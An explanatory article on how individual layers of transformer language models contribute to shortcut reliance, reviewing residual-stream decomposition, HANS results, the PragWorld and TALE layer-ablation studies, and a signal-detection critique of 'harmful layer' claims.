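# Layer-wise contributions to shortcut reliance in transformer language models

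## Layers, shortcuts and what it means to locate one

A transformer language model is a neural network that passes text through a stack of similar layers to make a prediction, such as the next word. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Switching off a single layer can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the layer, as it did in one test of dialogue comprehension. The layers whose removal raises accuracy may be the ones that carry shortcuts, which are rules based on cues that usually accompany the right answer but do not make it right. Testing this requires a way to measure what one layer contributes and a way to tell a shortcut from a sound rule.

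### A prediction as a sum

The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer then computes two outputs. Its attention part consists of several attention heads, units that copy information from some token positions to others. Its MLP part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. Neither output replaces the vector already there: the layer adds both to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. In a model with n layers, the final vector at a position is

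x = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where e is the embedding, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer i.

An output matrix turns x into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has a column in the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of x with that column. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one share per layer. For a question with two possible answers, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies the same split to the logit difference, which is one answer's logit minus the other's. Let d be the right answer's column minus the wrong answer's column. The direct contribution of layer i is then (aᵢ + mᵢ) · d, and a positive value favours the right answer.

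Normalisation complicates this. Real models rescale x just before the output matrix by an amount that depends on all of x, so the shares are not strictly independent. The usual remedy, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also uses, is to take the scale from the actual run and hold it fixed, so that the shares add up again.

### Four layers, two inputs

Suppose a model that answers yes-or-no questions has four layers, numbered 1 to 4, and its embedding contributes nothing. The right answer is "yes" for input A and "no" for input B. The numbers below are invented.

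| Layer | Adds on input A | Running total, A | Adds on input B | Running total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 0.5 |

On input A the final logit difference is +1.0, so the model answers correctly, with a probability of about 73% if "yes" and "no" are the only options. Layer 4 appears to reduce the model's confidence. Without it, the logit difference would be +2.5 and the probability about 92%. Removing layer 4 would not change accuracy on A, because the answer is already correct.

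Layer 4 adds 1.5 in favour of "no" on both inputs, which counts against the right answer on A and for it on B. Switching it off leaves B at −1.0, a wrong answer, so accuracy drops from two out of two to one out of two. In the studies of harmful layers, a layer is useful if removing it lowers accuracy and harmful if removing it raises accuracy, so layer 4 is useful here. Neither term implies anything about the cause, and a negative contribution on one input isn't enough to show that a layer is useful or harmful.

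Studies of narrow tasks in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, found attention heads that consistently lowered the right answer's score, among them head 7 of layer 10 (counting from 0). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what that head does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the passage, the head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect and reduces the model's overall prediction error. The head had looked harmful because it was tested on a task where the right answer was a name that had already appeared.

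Layers routinely make opposing contributions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over roughly 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. Two vectors can oppose each other overall without doing so along d, so this result does not translate directly into logit differences, but it does make negative values in a table like the one above unsurprising. Attention and the MLP within a single layer can also oppose each other, which can make the layer's net contribution smaller than either of theirs. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studied prompts that forbid a particular word,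 attention in the last layers lowered the forbidden word's score while the MLPs in those layers raised it.

The table can also mislead about the effect of removing a layer. Deleting layer 4's row gives the right result, leaving normalisation aside, because no layer comes after it. Deleting layer 2's row predicts that input A's total would rise from 1.0 to 1.5, but layers 3 and 4 would now receive a different vector and compute different outputs. If half of layer 3's +1.0 was a correction of layer 2, layer 3 might now add only +0.5, and the total would stay at 1.0. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the sum is exact for the run that produced it but may not hold after an intervention, because every later term depends non-linearly on the earlier ones.

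Experiments support this. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer adjusts how strongly it corrects the preceding layer's output based on how strong that output is. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues switched off attention layers and saw other layers compensate. Measuring a layer's direct contribution is therefore different from measuring the effect of removing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that only interventions can capture a layer's indirect effects, which pass through later layers.

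### When a rule scores well for the wrong reason

In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could reach that answer by identifying who paid whom. It could also use a cruder rule and answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. That rule would give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong because the judge is then the one who paid.

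Word overlap here is a spurious signal, a feature of the input that correlates with the answer in some data but does not determine it. The overlap rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that uses a spurious signal in place of what the task requires. A dataset can contain the signal without a given model having learned the shortcut.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines a spurious correlation in the data between an attribute a and a label y as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This definition alone is too broad, because legitimate evidence for the label also satisfies it. Calling a correlation spurious requires a judgement about the task, which Ravuru and Srivastava make by asking a language model for surface patterns that are not logically necessary to the answer.

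In MNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset used to train many inference models, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. This association alone does not show that any model relies on the word. To test for reliance, researchers edit a pattern out of a sentence pair, preserve the relation between the two sentences' meanings, and check whether the model's prediction changes. Of ten patterns, the edits confirmed reliance on nine for BERT, a widely studied Google model, and six for its close relative RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data.

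The best-known demonstration of the overlap rule comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They first counted how often the rule gives the right label in MNLI's training data. Among pairs whose hypothesis words all appear in the premise, it was right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times, an accuracy of 89%. Even those 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

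McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 template-generated pairs. The pairs cover the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, the subsequence rule (a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words) and the constituent rule (a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it). The relevant rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the rules were right. Where they were wrong, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with 50% for guessing.

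Difficulty alone does not explain the gap. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, without favoring either answer.

An ordinary test set cannot reveal this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and shares its regularities, as Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, point out. Planting a cue makes the effect easy to see. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews, never in one-star reviews, always in five-star ones, and at rates in between for the rest. BERT predicted the star rating with 63.4% accuracy when the test reviews followed the same pattern and 36.4% when they reversed it. (Other researchers have planted actor names, for a similar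 reason: they then know exactly which cue to look for inside the model.)

Most of these numbers come from models that are now small and old, but HANS has also been used to test newer ones. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) applied it to large language models. More recent evidence is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all nouns from MNLI items, and GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. A model might do this by using surface cues, by having seen the items before, or by making sensible inferences from the remaining words.

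### Looking inside

Because HANS examines only a model's outputs, it can show that the model behaves as if it followed the overlap rule, but not where in the network the rule sits. Most of the evidence about location comes from four methods.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. Zeroing can push the residual stream into a state that never occurred in training, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the later layers' response to that state rather than the loss of the component.

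Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run and measures how much the output changes. Patching from "The judge was paid by the actor" into "The actor was paid by the judge" would isolate the effect of word order, because the two premises contain the same words.

The logit lens applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it skipped the later layers. For input A in the invented example, it would give the running totals 2.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.0.

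A probe is a small classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from that layer, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the property.

### Four claims about a layer and a cue

"This layer carries the shortcut" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

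- The layer encodes the cue: a probe recovers the cue from the layer's activations on new inputs, and does clearly better than the same probe trained on scrambled labels.
- The layer uses the cue: changing only the cue-related part of its activity, on inputs that are otherwise alike, moves the model's answer in the direction the cue predicts.
- Removing the layer raises accuracy: ablation improves the score on test items other than those that singled the layer out, by more than chance variation would.
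- Changing the layer cures the reliance: after an edit or retraining confined to that layer, the model answers correctly where cue and answer part, including on kinds of example the change did not cover, and keeps its ordinary accuracy.

A model can encode information without using it, as BERT seems to do with subjects and objects. Other work had found BERT good at subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the two ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information but had not learned from MNLI how it applied to inference. Likewise, a layer can clearly encode a cue such as word overlap without any later part of the model using it.

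A layer can use a cue without lowering accuracy. On MNLI, the overlap rule is right on about nine in ten of the pairs it applies to, so a layer that carried it would probably appear useful there, because removing it would lose more correct answers than it gained. On the half of HANS where the rule fails, the same layer would appear harmful. Whether a layer counts as harmful therefore depends on the test set, and a search for harmful layers on ordinary data could miss a layer that carries a shortcut. A layer can also lower accuracy without using any particular cue. Removing it may help because it overcorrects for a neighbouring layer or favours one answer whatever the input.

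*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models often complete with "bird". The models preferred "bird" less strongly than they did without the negation, a sign that some part of the network was processing "cannot" correctly and another part was outweighing it. Ablating certain attention modules largely restored the expected preference. Because the cue in these prompts points to the wrong answer, the result supports both the claim that these modules contribute to the shortcut and the claim that the shortcut harms the models' answers. To count as a fix, ablation would also have to leave the models working well on other inputs.

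Training a model out of a shortcut does not necessarily show where in the network the shortcut was. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the original training set, and it then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. Retraining could change the whole network, so the result does not single out a layer. When they left out the added pairs in which a passive premise, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", entailed the hypothesis, BERT got 0% of such cases right. The added pairs still included many passive premises labeled "non-entailment", and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

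## Switching off one MLP at a time in a dialogue test

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to connect harmful layers with shortcuts. They tested dialogue comprehension by asking language models yes-or-no questions about short conversations, switched off the MLP in one layer at a time, and noted which removals raised accuracy. They took the gains as a sign that those layers contain "spurious signals or shortcut patterns", but whether the gains support that interpretation depends on what else could have raised accuracy.

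### Conversations with one detail changed

The benchmark, PragWorld, draws on two earlier datasets. In GRICE, two speakers discuss who left which objects in which room. CICERO has more natural dialogues. In one, a patient with a stomach ache tells a doctor that the bananas that evening were "a bit green", and the question is whether the patient ate ripe bananas.

Vashistha and colleagues took 77 conversations from these datasets and changed small details by hand to make a set of 500 items. They used seven kinds of alteration. Negation turns "he didn't" into "he did". A quantity change turns two strawberries into three, a quantifier change turns "all" into "some", and a change of logical connective turns "apples and oranges" into "apples or oranges". Variable substitution replaces one person, object or place with another, while a variable swap exchanges two of them. The last kind adds an odd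 detail, such as a birthday cake that changes colour whenever someone claps. Some alterations change the right answer. For example, if "Jack put apples and oranges in the backyard" is changed to "Jack put apples or oranges in the backyard", there may no longer be any apples there.

A second, synthetic set has 2,114 items. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new conversations modelled on 104 originals, simple algorithms altered them, and the researchers labelled the answers by hand. This set has no negations or odd details.

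The main score is robust accuracy, the percentage of conversations for which a model answers correctly for the original and every altered version. The published percentages for the manual set are consistent with 98 originals and 402 altered versions, so each conversation changes robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The table gives results on the manual set, in per cent. The last column shows robust accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on the synthetic set.

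| Model | Robust accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" | Robust accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 93.7 | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.0 | 66.1 | 86.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3 | 10.8 | 96.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 54.9 | 94.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.4 | 93.5 | 28.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 47.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |
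| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.2 | 70.8 | 93.3 | – |

Most of these models answer "no" too readily. Llama-3.2-1B does little better than a program that always answers "no", although Qwen2.5-1.5B heavily favors "yes". The four larger models in the supplement, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, also favor "no", each scoring at least 93% when the correct answer is "no" and at most 71% when it is "yes". Vashistha and colleagues benchmarked these larger models but did not ablate them.

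Part of the gap comes from particular kinds of question. GPT-3.5 answered "no" to all 90 questions about whether someone was sure of something, although the right answer was "yes" for 57 of them.

### Accuracy with one MLP missing

Vashistha and colleagues set the MLP output of layer ℓ to zero at every token position and left everything else running. They then took whichever of the two answers had the higher probability:

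ŷ = argmax P(y | x, q; MLPℓ → 0), with y either "yes" or "no"

Here x is the conversation and q is the question. Let A_ℓ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly with the MLP in layer ℓ switched off, and A₀ the share that the intact model answers correctly. Layer ℓ is useful if A_ℓ < A₀ and harmful if A_ℓ > A₀.

The main results are for Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, while layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. Layer numbers start at 0, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 32 layers for this design, so layer 31 is the last.

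The harmful layers mattered most for items that changed a logical connective and least for items that swapped variables. After ordinary fine-tuning, these layers affected both kinds of item less. For logical connectives, this change was clearest in the early layers. Zeroing the final layers now lowered accuracy on both kinds.

The paper and its supplement show these changes only as lines on a graph, without giving the numbers. The formula averages over "the entire dataset", which could mean the manual set, the synthetic set or both. The choice could matter a good deal because Phi-3.5-mini does worse on the manual set when the answer is "yes" (66% against 86%), but worse on the synthetic set when the answer is "no" (70% against 91%).

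### Patching one conversation into another

The study's other method, direct effect patching, is activation patching of the residual stream at layer ℓ, from the run on an altered conversation x̂ into the run on the original x. The direct effect is the resulting change in the probability of ŷ*, the right answer for the altered conversation:

DE_ℓ = P(ŷ* | x, q; residuals of x̂ at layer ℓ) − P(ŷ* | x, q)

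Despite its name, this quantity includes every effect the replaced vectors have through later layers, so it differs from a layer's direct contribution to the logits.

Vashistha and colleagues patch the positions that line up between the two texts. Where both texts have the same word, the two runs start from the same embedding, so an early patch should change little. A later patch has an effect once attention has carried information about the altered word to those positions.

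In one example, patches up to layer 16 hardly affected the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, but its confidence changed sharply between layers 16 and 17. In another, the sharp change came between layers 14 and 15 for the fine-tuned versions of both Phi and Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, confidence rose at layer 5 and fell steeply between layers 15 and 16. The researchers chose these single examples because the models answered both versions correctly. The results suggest roughly where an altered word begins to affect the answer. They don't show whether a model used a shortcut or understood the dialogue, because the patch carries every difference between the two conversations, including the evidence that a careful reader would use.

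### Two training penalties

Vashistha and colleagues also tried to train away the influence of the harmful layers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss L_CE, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. They added two terms:

L = L_CE + α · L_amplify + β · L_suppress

Harmful Layer Suppression uses the last term, which is the squared length of the MLP's output vector, averaged over tokens, examples and the chosen harmful layers. The model can lower this term only by shrinking those outputs. Useful Layer Amplification uses the middle term, which is the average loss of small two-layer classifiers, one attached to the MLP output of each chosen useful layer and trained to predict the right answer.

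Neither the suppression term nor the amplification term refers to a cue. Suppression shrinks the MLP's output whether it helps or hurts. Amplification rewards any information in that output that predicts the label, which could include a shortcut if the training data contain one.

Vashistha and colleagues tested each penalty on two models, with a weight of 0.001 each time.

| Model | Layers for suppression | Layers for amplification |
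|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7, 11, 13, 17, 31 | 2, 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5, 15, 19, 20 | 0, 3, 13 |

In three of the four retrained models, zeroing any single MLP lowered accuracy, so no layer still met the definition of harmful. For the fourth, Phi-3.5-mini with suppression, the paper provides a graph but does not report whether the same was true.

It is hard to attribute this to the penalties, because the loss still contains L_CE. Every one of these runs therefore also included ordinary fine-tuning, which had already weakened the harmful layers in Phi-3.5-mini. Separating the two effects would take a run on the same data with α and β set to zero, followed by the same ablations on every layer. The paper reports no such comparison and no robust accuracy for either penalty. The gains of 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini (three conversations out of 98) and 17 for Qwen2.5-7B come from ordinary fine-tuning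 alone. The *PRAGWORLD* project page attributes significantly better robustness to the penalties, but its figures are also for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does a gain in accuracy reveal a shortcut?

The study never identifies a cue, and its alterations cannot isolate a spurious signal because they change what a conversation means. The benchmark does allow an indirect check of whether a model ignores the altered words. Such a model would keep its original answer, so it would score much lower on alterations that change the right answer than on those that preserve it. Phi-3.5-mini scores 74.1% on the first group and 74.4% on the second, so it is unlikely to use this shortcut as a general habit, though many others remain possible.

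A layer can also count as harmful by chance, because the definition requires only one extra correct answer when its MLP is zeroed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing an MLP changes the model's answer to 30 of 500 questions, correcting 20 and spoiling 10. Accuracy rises by two points. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a gain at least this large would still occur about 5% of the time, or in one or two of 32 layers. A standard correction for 32 comparisons would require roughly 24 corrected and 6 spoiled, a gain of 3.6 points. The threshold should be stricter still, since many PragWorld questions concern versions of the same conversation and a model's errors on them are probably correlated.

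PragWorld would also benefit from a comparison with randomly chosen layers, which it lacks. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which examines why models write the wrong sign in mathematics, removed a chosen set of late MLPs together and compared the effect with that of 40 random sets of five layers. The chosen set had the larger effect in three of five models.

Zero is also an arbitrary value for a component's output, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. One alternative is to substitute the component's output on a contrasting input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that hurts the model least. It concludes that older methods mostly measure the disruption to later computation and poorly estimate how much the lost information mattered.

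Layer 2, one of the three useful layers, may look useful because the model can barely function without it, whatever the task. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) found that deleting a single weight from an early MLP in Llama-7B destroys the model's ability to generate text. The index in Apple's *the super weight* lists such weights in the MLPs of layers 2 and 4 of Phi-3-mini, a close relative of Phi-3.5-mini. If this explanation is right, layer 4 should look useful too, but Vashistha and colleagues do not list it among the useful layers.

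### How a shifted lean can look like a cure

Disruption usually lowers accuracy, so a change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" explains the gains more easily. In the following invented example, a model answers ten questions. Each number is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model answers "yes" when the number is positive. One MLP adds −1.0 to every question's number, regardless of the conversation.

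| Right answer | Intact model | Correct | MLP zeroed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.5, 1.5, 0.6, −0.3, −0.7 | 3 of 5 | 3.5, 2.5, 1.6, 0.7, 0.3 | 5 of 5 |
| "No" | −3.0, −2.2, −1.8, −1.4, −0.4 | 5 of 5 | −2.0, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 0.6 | 4 of 5 |

Zeroing the MLP raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, so the layer counts as harmful. But the MLP cannot be using a shortcut, because its output does not depend on the input. Zeroing it also does not make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, since the ten scores stay in the same order.

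A different test set can reverse the label here too. If we add 1.5 to every score in the table, to represent questions that make the model lean towards "yes", zeroing the same MLP lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, so the layer would be labelled useful. Phi-3.5-mini leans towards "no" on one half of PragWorld and towards "yes" on the other, so the same reversal could happen there.

Real models contain components that favour one label regardless of the input. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) split each MLP's output into many fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. They looked for vectors that favour one label and whose coefficients hardly vary between inputs. In Llama-2 7B, the MLP vectors taken together favoured the word "positive" over "negative" before the model had read any review, and the model predicted "positive" more often. Masking the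 biased vectors, along with similarly biased attention heads, raised accuracy across 12 datasets. *UniBias* masked selected parts of layers, whereas Vashistha and colleagues zeroed whole MLPs, but its result shows that removing an input-independent preference can be enough to raise accuracy.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, separates the two possibilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that must decide whether to act, for example by using a tool. Let H be the share of "yes" cases that the model answers "yes", and F the share of "no" cases that it wrongly answers "yes". With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

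d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the cases apart. The criterion, c, measures its bias toward one answer, and a positive value means a bias against "yes". Dong and colleagues deliberately shifted the criterion in several models without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had acted too rarely and fell in those that had acted too often.

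Phi-3.5-mini's published scores correspond to d′ = 1.50 and c = +0.34 on PragWorld's manual set, and d′ = 1.86 and c = −0.39 on the synthetic set. If the model's evidence follows the normal distributions that signal detection theory assumes, the best possible criterion would raise its accuracy on the manual set from 75.0% to about 77.6% without improving comprehension. An ablation gain of less than about 2.6 percentage points on that set could therefore come entirely from a change in the model's bias toward one answer.

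Such shifts can be large in practice. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy on the manual set from 69% to 79%, mostly because the model answered "yes" more often. By the same formulas, the change in its criterion would have raised accuracy to about 77% with no change in sensitivity.

The last layer is easy to test because zeroing its MLP removes only that MLP's contribution to the logits, normalisation aside. Plotting this contribution for each question would show whether it is roughly constant, like the −1.0 in the example, or depends on the conversation.

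### The case for the shortcut reading

Vashistha and colleagues write that the influence of harmful layers "typically" comes from spurious signals or shortcuts, which allows for exceptions. In earlier work on negated prompts, ablating certain attention modules counteracted a known shortcut.

The uneven effect across alterations is perhaps the best evidence in PragWorld itself that zeroing a harmful layer does more than make "yes" more likely. If it did only that, the largest gains should come where the model most often says "no" by mistake. For GPT-3.5, the only model with a published breakdown, accuracy on "yes" questions is 75% for logical connectives and 37.5% for variable swaps. Swaps should then gain more than connectives, but in Phi-3.5-mini connectives gained more. This argument only works if Phi-3.5-mini makes similar mistakes, and its breakdown could easily differ.

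A bias towards "no" might itself count as a shortcut. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, and they call this shortcut behaviour. A layer would fit Vashistha and colleagues' description reasonably well if it pushed the model towards "no" more strongly as the model became less certain, but not if the push were constant.

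Other evidence suggests that the lean towards "no" is tied to the word itself. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reworded neutral questions with options A and B as yes-or-no questions. In English, this raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. With the wording reversed so that "no" expressed the opposite opinion, all but one model still chose "no" more often. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) also finds a lean towards "no" in reasoning tasks and measures it through attention. The MLPs may therefore be only part of the source.

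On current evidence, a shift in which answer the model favors explains the gains in PragWorld at least as well as a shortcut does. The two explanations predict different results, so an experiment could distinguish them.

### A measurement that would decide

The experiment needs a specific cue. For instance, a model might answer "yes" to "Did Jack put the limes in the bedroom?" whenever one speaker mentions the limes and the bedroom together. Researchers could write some conversations in which the two appear together but the answer is "no", and others in which they appear apart but the answer is "yes". They would then zero the MLPs one at a time and score the two kinds of conversation separately.

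If a layer carries the shortcut, removing it should help both where the answer is "yes" and where it is "no". If the layer only pushes towards "no", removing it should help where the answer is "yes" and hurt where it is "no". Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes a related point about models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Strong reliance on a cue can make a model rank conflict items in the wrong order, which would give a negative d′, but a lean towards one answer cannot, because it moves every judgement in the same direction.

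Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, made this kind of measurement on Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. One fine-tuned version did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked attention from each option's marker, the position where the model scores that option, to the option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 (counting from 0). The rate fell to 16.2% (95% interval 12.6% to 20.7%). On two question families not used to choose the layers, it fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

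Khan and colleagues blocked attention rather than zeroing MLPs, so their result is not evidence about Phi-3.5-mini's harmful layers. It does show that ordinary accuracy can be a poor measure of reliance on a shortcut. With the names in their proper places, blocking attention lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 90.0%, a difference of one question in 320. PragWorld's rule would therefore class the blocked connections as useful, even though they carried most of the shortcut.

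## Removing whole layers on other tasks

PragWorld is a single benchmark, and its ablations left attention in place. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed entire layers, attention and MLP together, and tested the models on nine other benchmarks. In all five models, some removals raised accuracy. Harmful layers therefore seem common, but they vary from task to task, and at least one is a layer the same model relies on heavily for mathematics.

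### Choosing layers by trial

The method, TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), involves no training. It starts with the intact model and a validation set of questions with known answers.

1. Take out one layer, so that the residual stream passes straight from the layer before it to the layer after it, and measure accuracy on the validation set. Put the layer back and do the same for every other layer.
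2. Delete the layer whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat with the shortened model until even the best removal leaves accuracy more than 8% below the intact model's.

This produces a series of progressively shorter models, and Naim and colleagues take the most accurate one. The search never restores a deleted layer, so it can miss better combinations.

The best of 32 removals would appear to raise accuracy on the validation set even if no layer did any harm. Naim and colleagues avoid this by choosing layers on 500 to 1,500 examples from the training data and reporting accuracy on separate questions. Accuracy on those questions rose on all nine benchmarks for each of four mid-sized models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Lucie 7B), with a median gain of just under 4 points across the 36 pairings. It also rose on all nine for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The table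 shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B without worked examples in the prompt, with layers numbered from 1 to 32.

| Benchmark | Intact model (%) | Best shortened model (%) | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.0 | 90.4 | 19, 20, 21, 29, 32 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 79.4 | 80.6 | 19, 20, 23, 27 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions on a passage) | 85.4 | 85.9 | 21, 23, 28 |
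| MMLU (academic subjects) | 48.8 | 53.8 | 21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9 | 73.8 | 19, 23, 28 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous references) | 53.8 | 54.1 | 23, 24, 26, 32 |
| BIG-Bench (true-or-false logic) | 77.2 | 85.6 | 14, 20, 22, 28, 29 |
| GSM8K-Hard (long arithmetic word problems) | 39.0 | 59.0 | 3 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 25.4 | 28.2 | 11, 22 |

The published standard deviations for this model are only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but they measure variation between random seeds and leave out variation from the choice of test questions. The gains on Winogrande and BoolQ could therefore easily be chance. The 20-point gain on GSM8K-Hard is less likely to be chance, although the test set is probably small, since several published scores on it, such as 37.08% and 60.67%, match whole numbers of correct answers out of 89.

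### Correct answers and well-formed ones

Some of the gain on GSM8K-Hard may come from the length or format of the output. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final number after four hash signs, and Naim and colleagues cut the output off at 200 tokens, so a correct solution that ran longer would score zero. Removing a layer could therefore raise the score by making the model's answers shorter, or its use of the hash signs more consistent, without improving its arithmetic.

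When the prompt included eight worked examples, the intact Llama model scored 60.67% and TALE found no layer worth removing, including layer 3. The examples thus helped about as much as deleting layer 3 had. Worked examples teach a method as well as a format, though, so this doesn't settle the matter. The scores also changed substantially under a different split of the data. Layer removal raised Llama's score from 15.1% to 37.1%, a similar gain from a much lower start, and the intact versions of the other three mid-sized models scored 13 to 36 points lower than before. Reshuffling the questions should not usually cause so large a change, so the answers were probably produced or read differently.

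Lucie's result on MMLU is the clearest case. The intact model scored 13.0% on the four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, and removing eight layers raised its score to 54.0%. The test allowed only one token of output, so any reply that didn't begin with an answer letter counted as wrong. Much of the 41-point gain probably comes from more replies beginning with a letter.

Answer format cannot explain all of the gains, however. Naim and colleagues also tested Llama by comparing the probabilities of the given options, which always yields a valid answer, and removing layers still raised accuracy by 5.2 points on BoolQ, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 on Winogrande. These gains, like those in PragWorld, could come from a shift in the model's preference for one option. The scoring method also affected accuracy more than removing layers did. On Winogrande, the intact model scored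 53.8% from its generated answers and 75.9% from the probabilities.

### One layer, several tasks

In Llama, TALE removed no single layer on more than four of the nine benchmarks. On the seven benchmarks without mathematics, all but one of the layers it removed are numbered 19 or higher. On the two mathematical ones, it removed layers 3, 11 and 22. Other models had different harmful layers on GSM8K-Hard: layer 12 in Lucie, and layers 6 and 22 in Mistral.

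These lists may exaggerate the differences between tasks, because a few validation questions can determine which of two about equally important layers is removed. On ARC-Easy, TALE removed layer 22 with 200 validation questions but layer 21 with 500. A better test is to remove the same layers on several tasks. Naim and colleagues deleted layers 19, 22, 23 and 27 together, which TALE could usually remove without loss on commonsense and science questions. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on ARC-Easy but fell by 0.9 on ARC-Challenge, 3.6 on Winogrande and 7.5 on CommonsenseQA.

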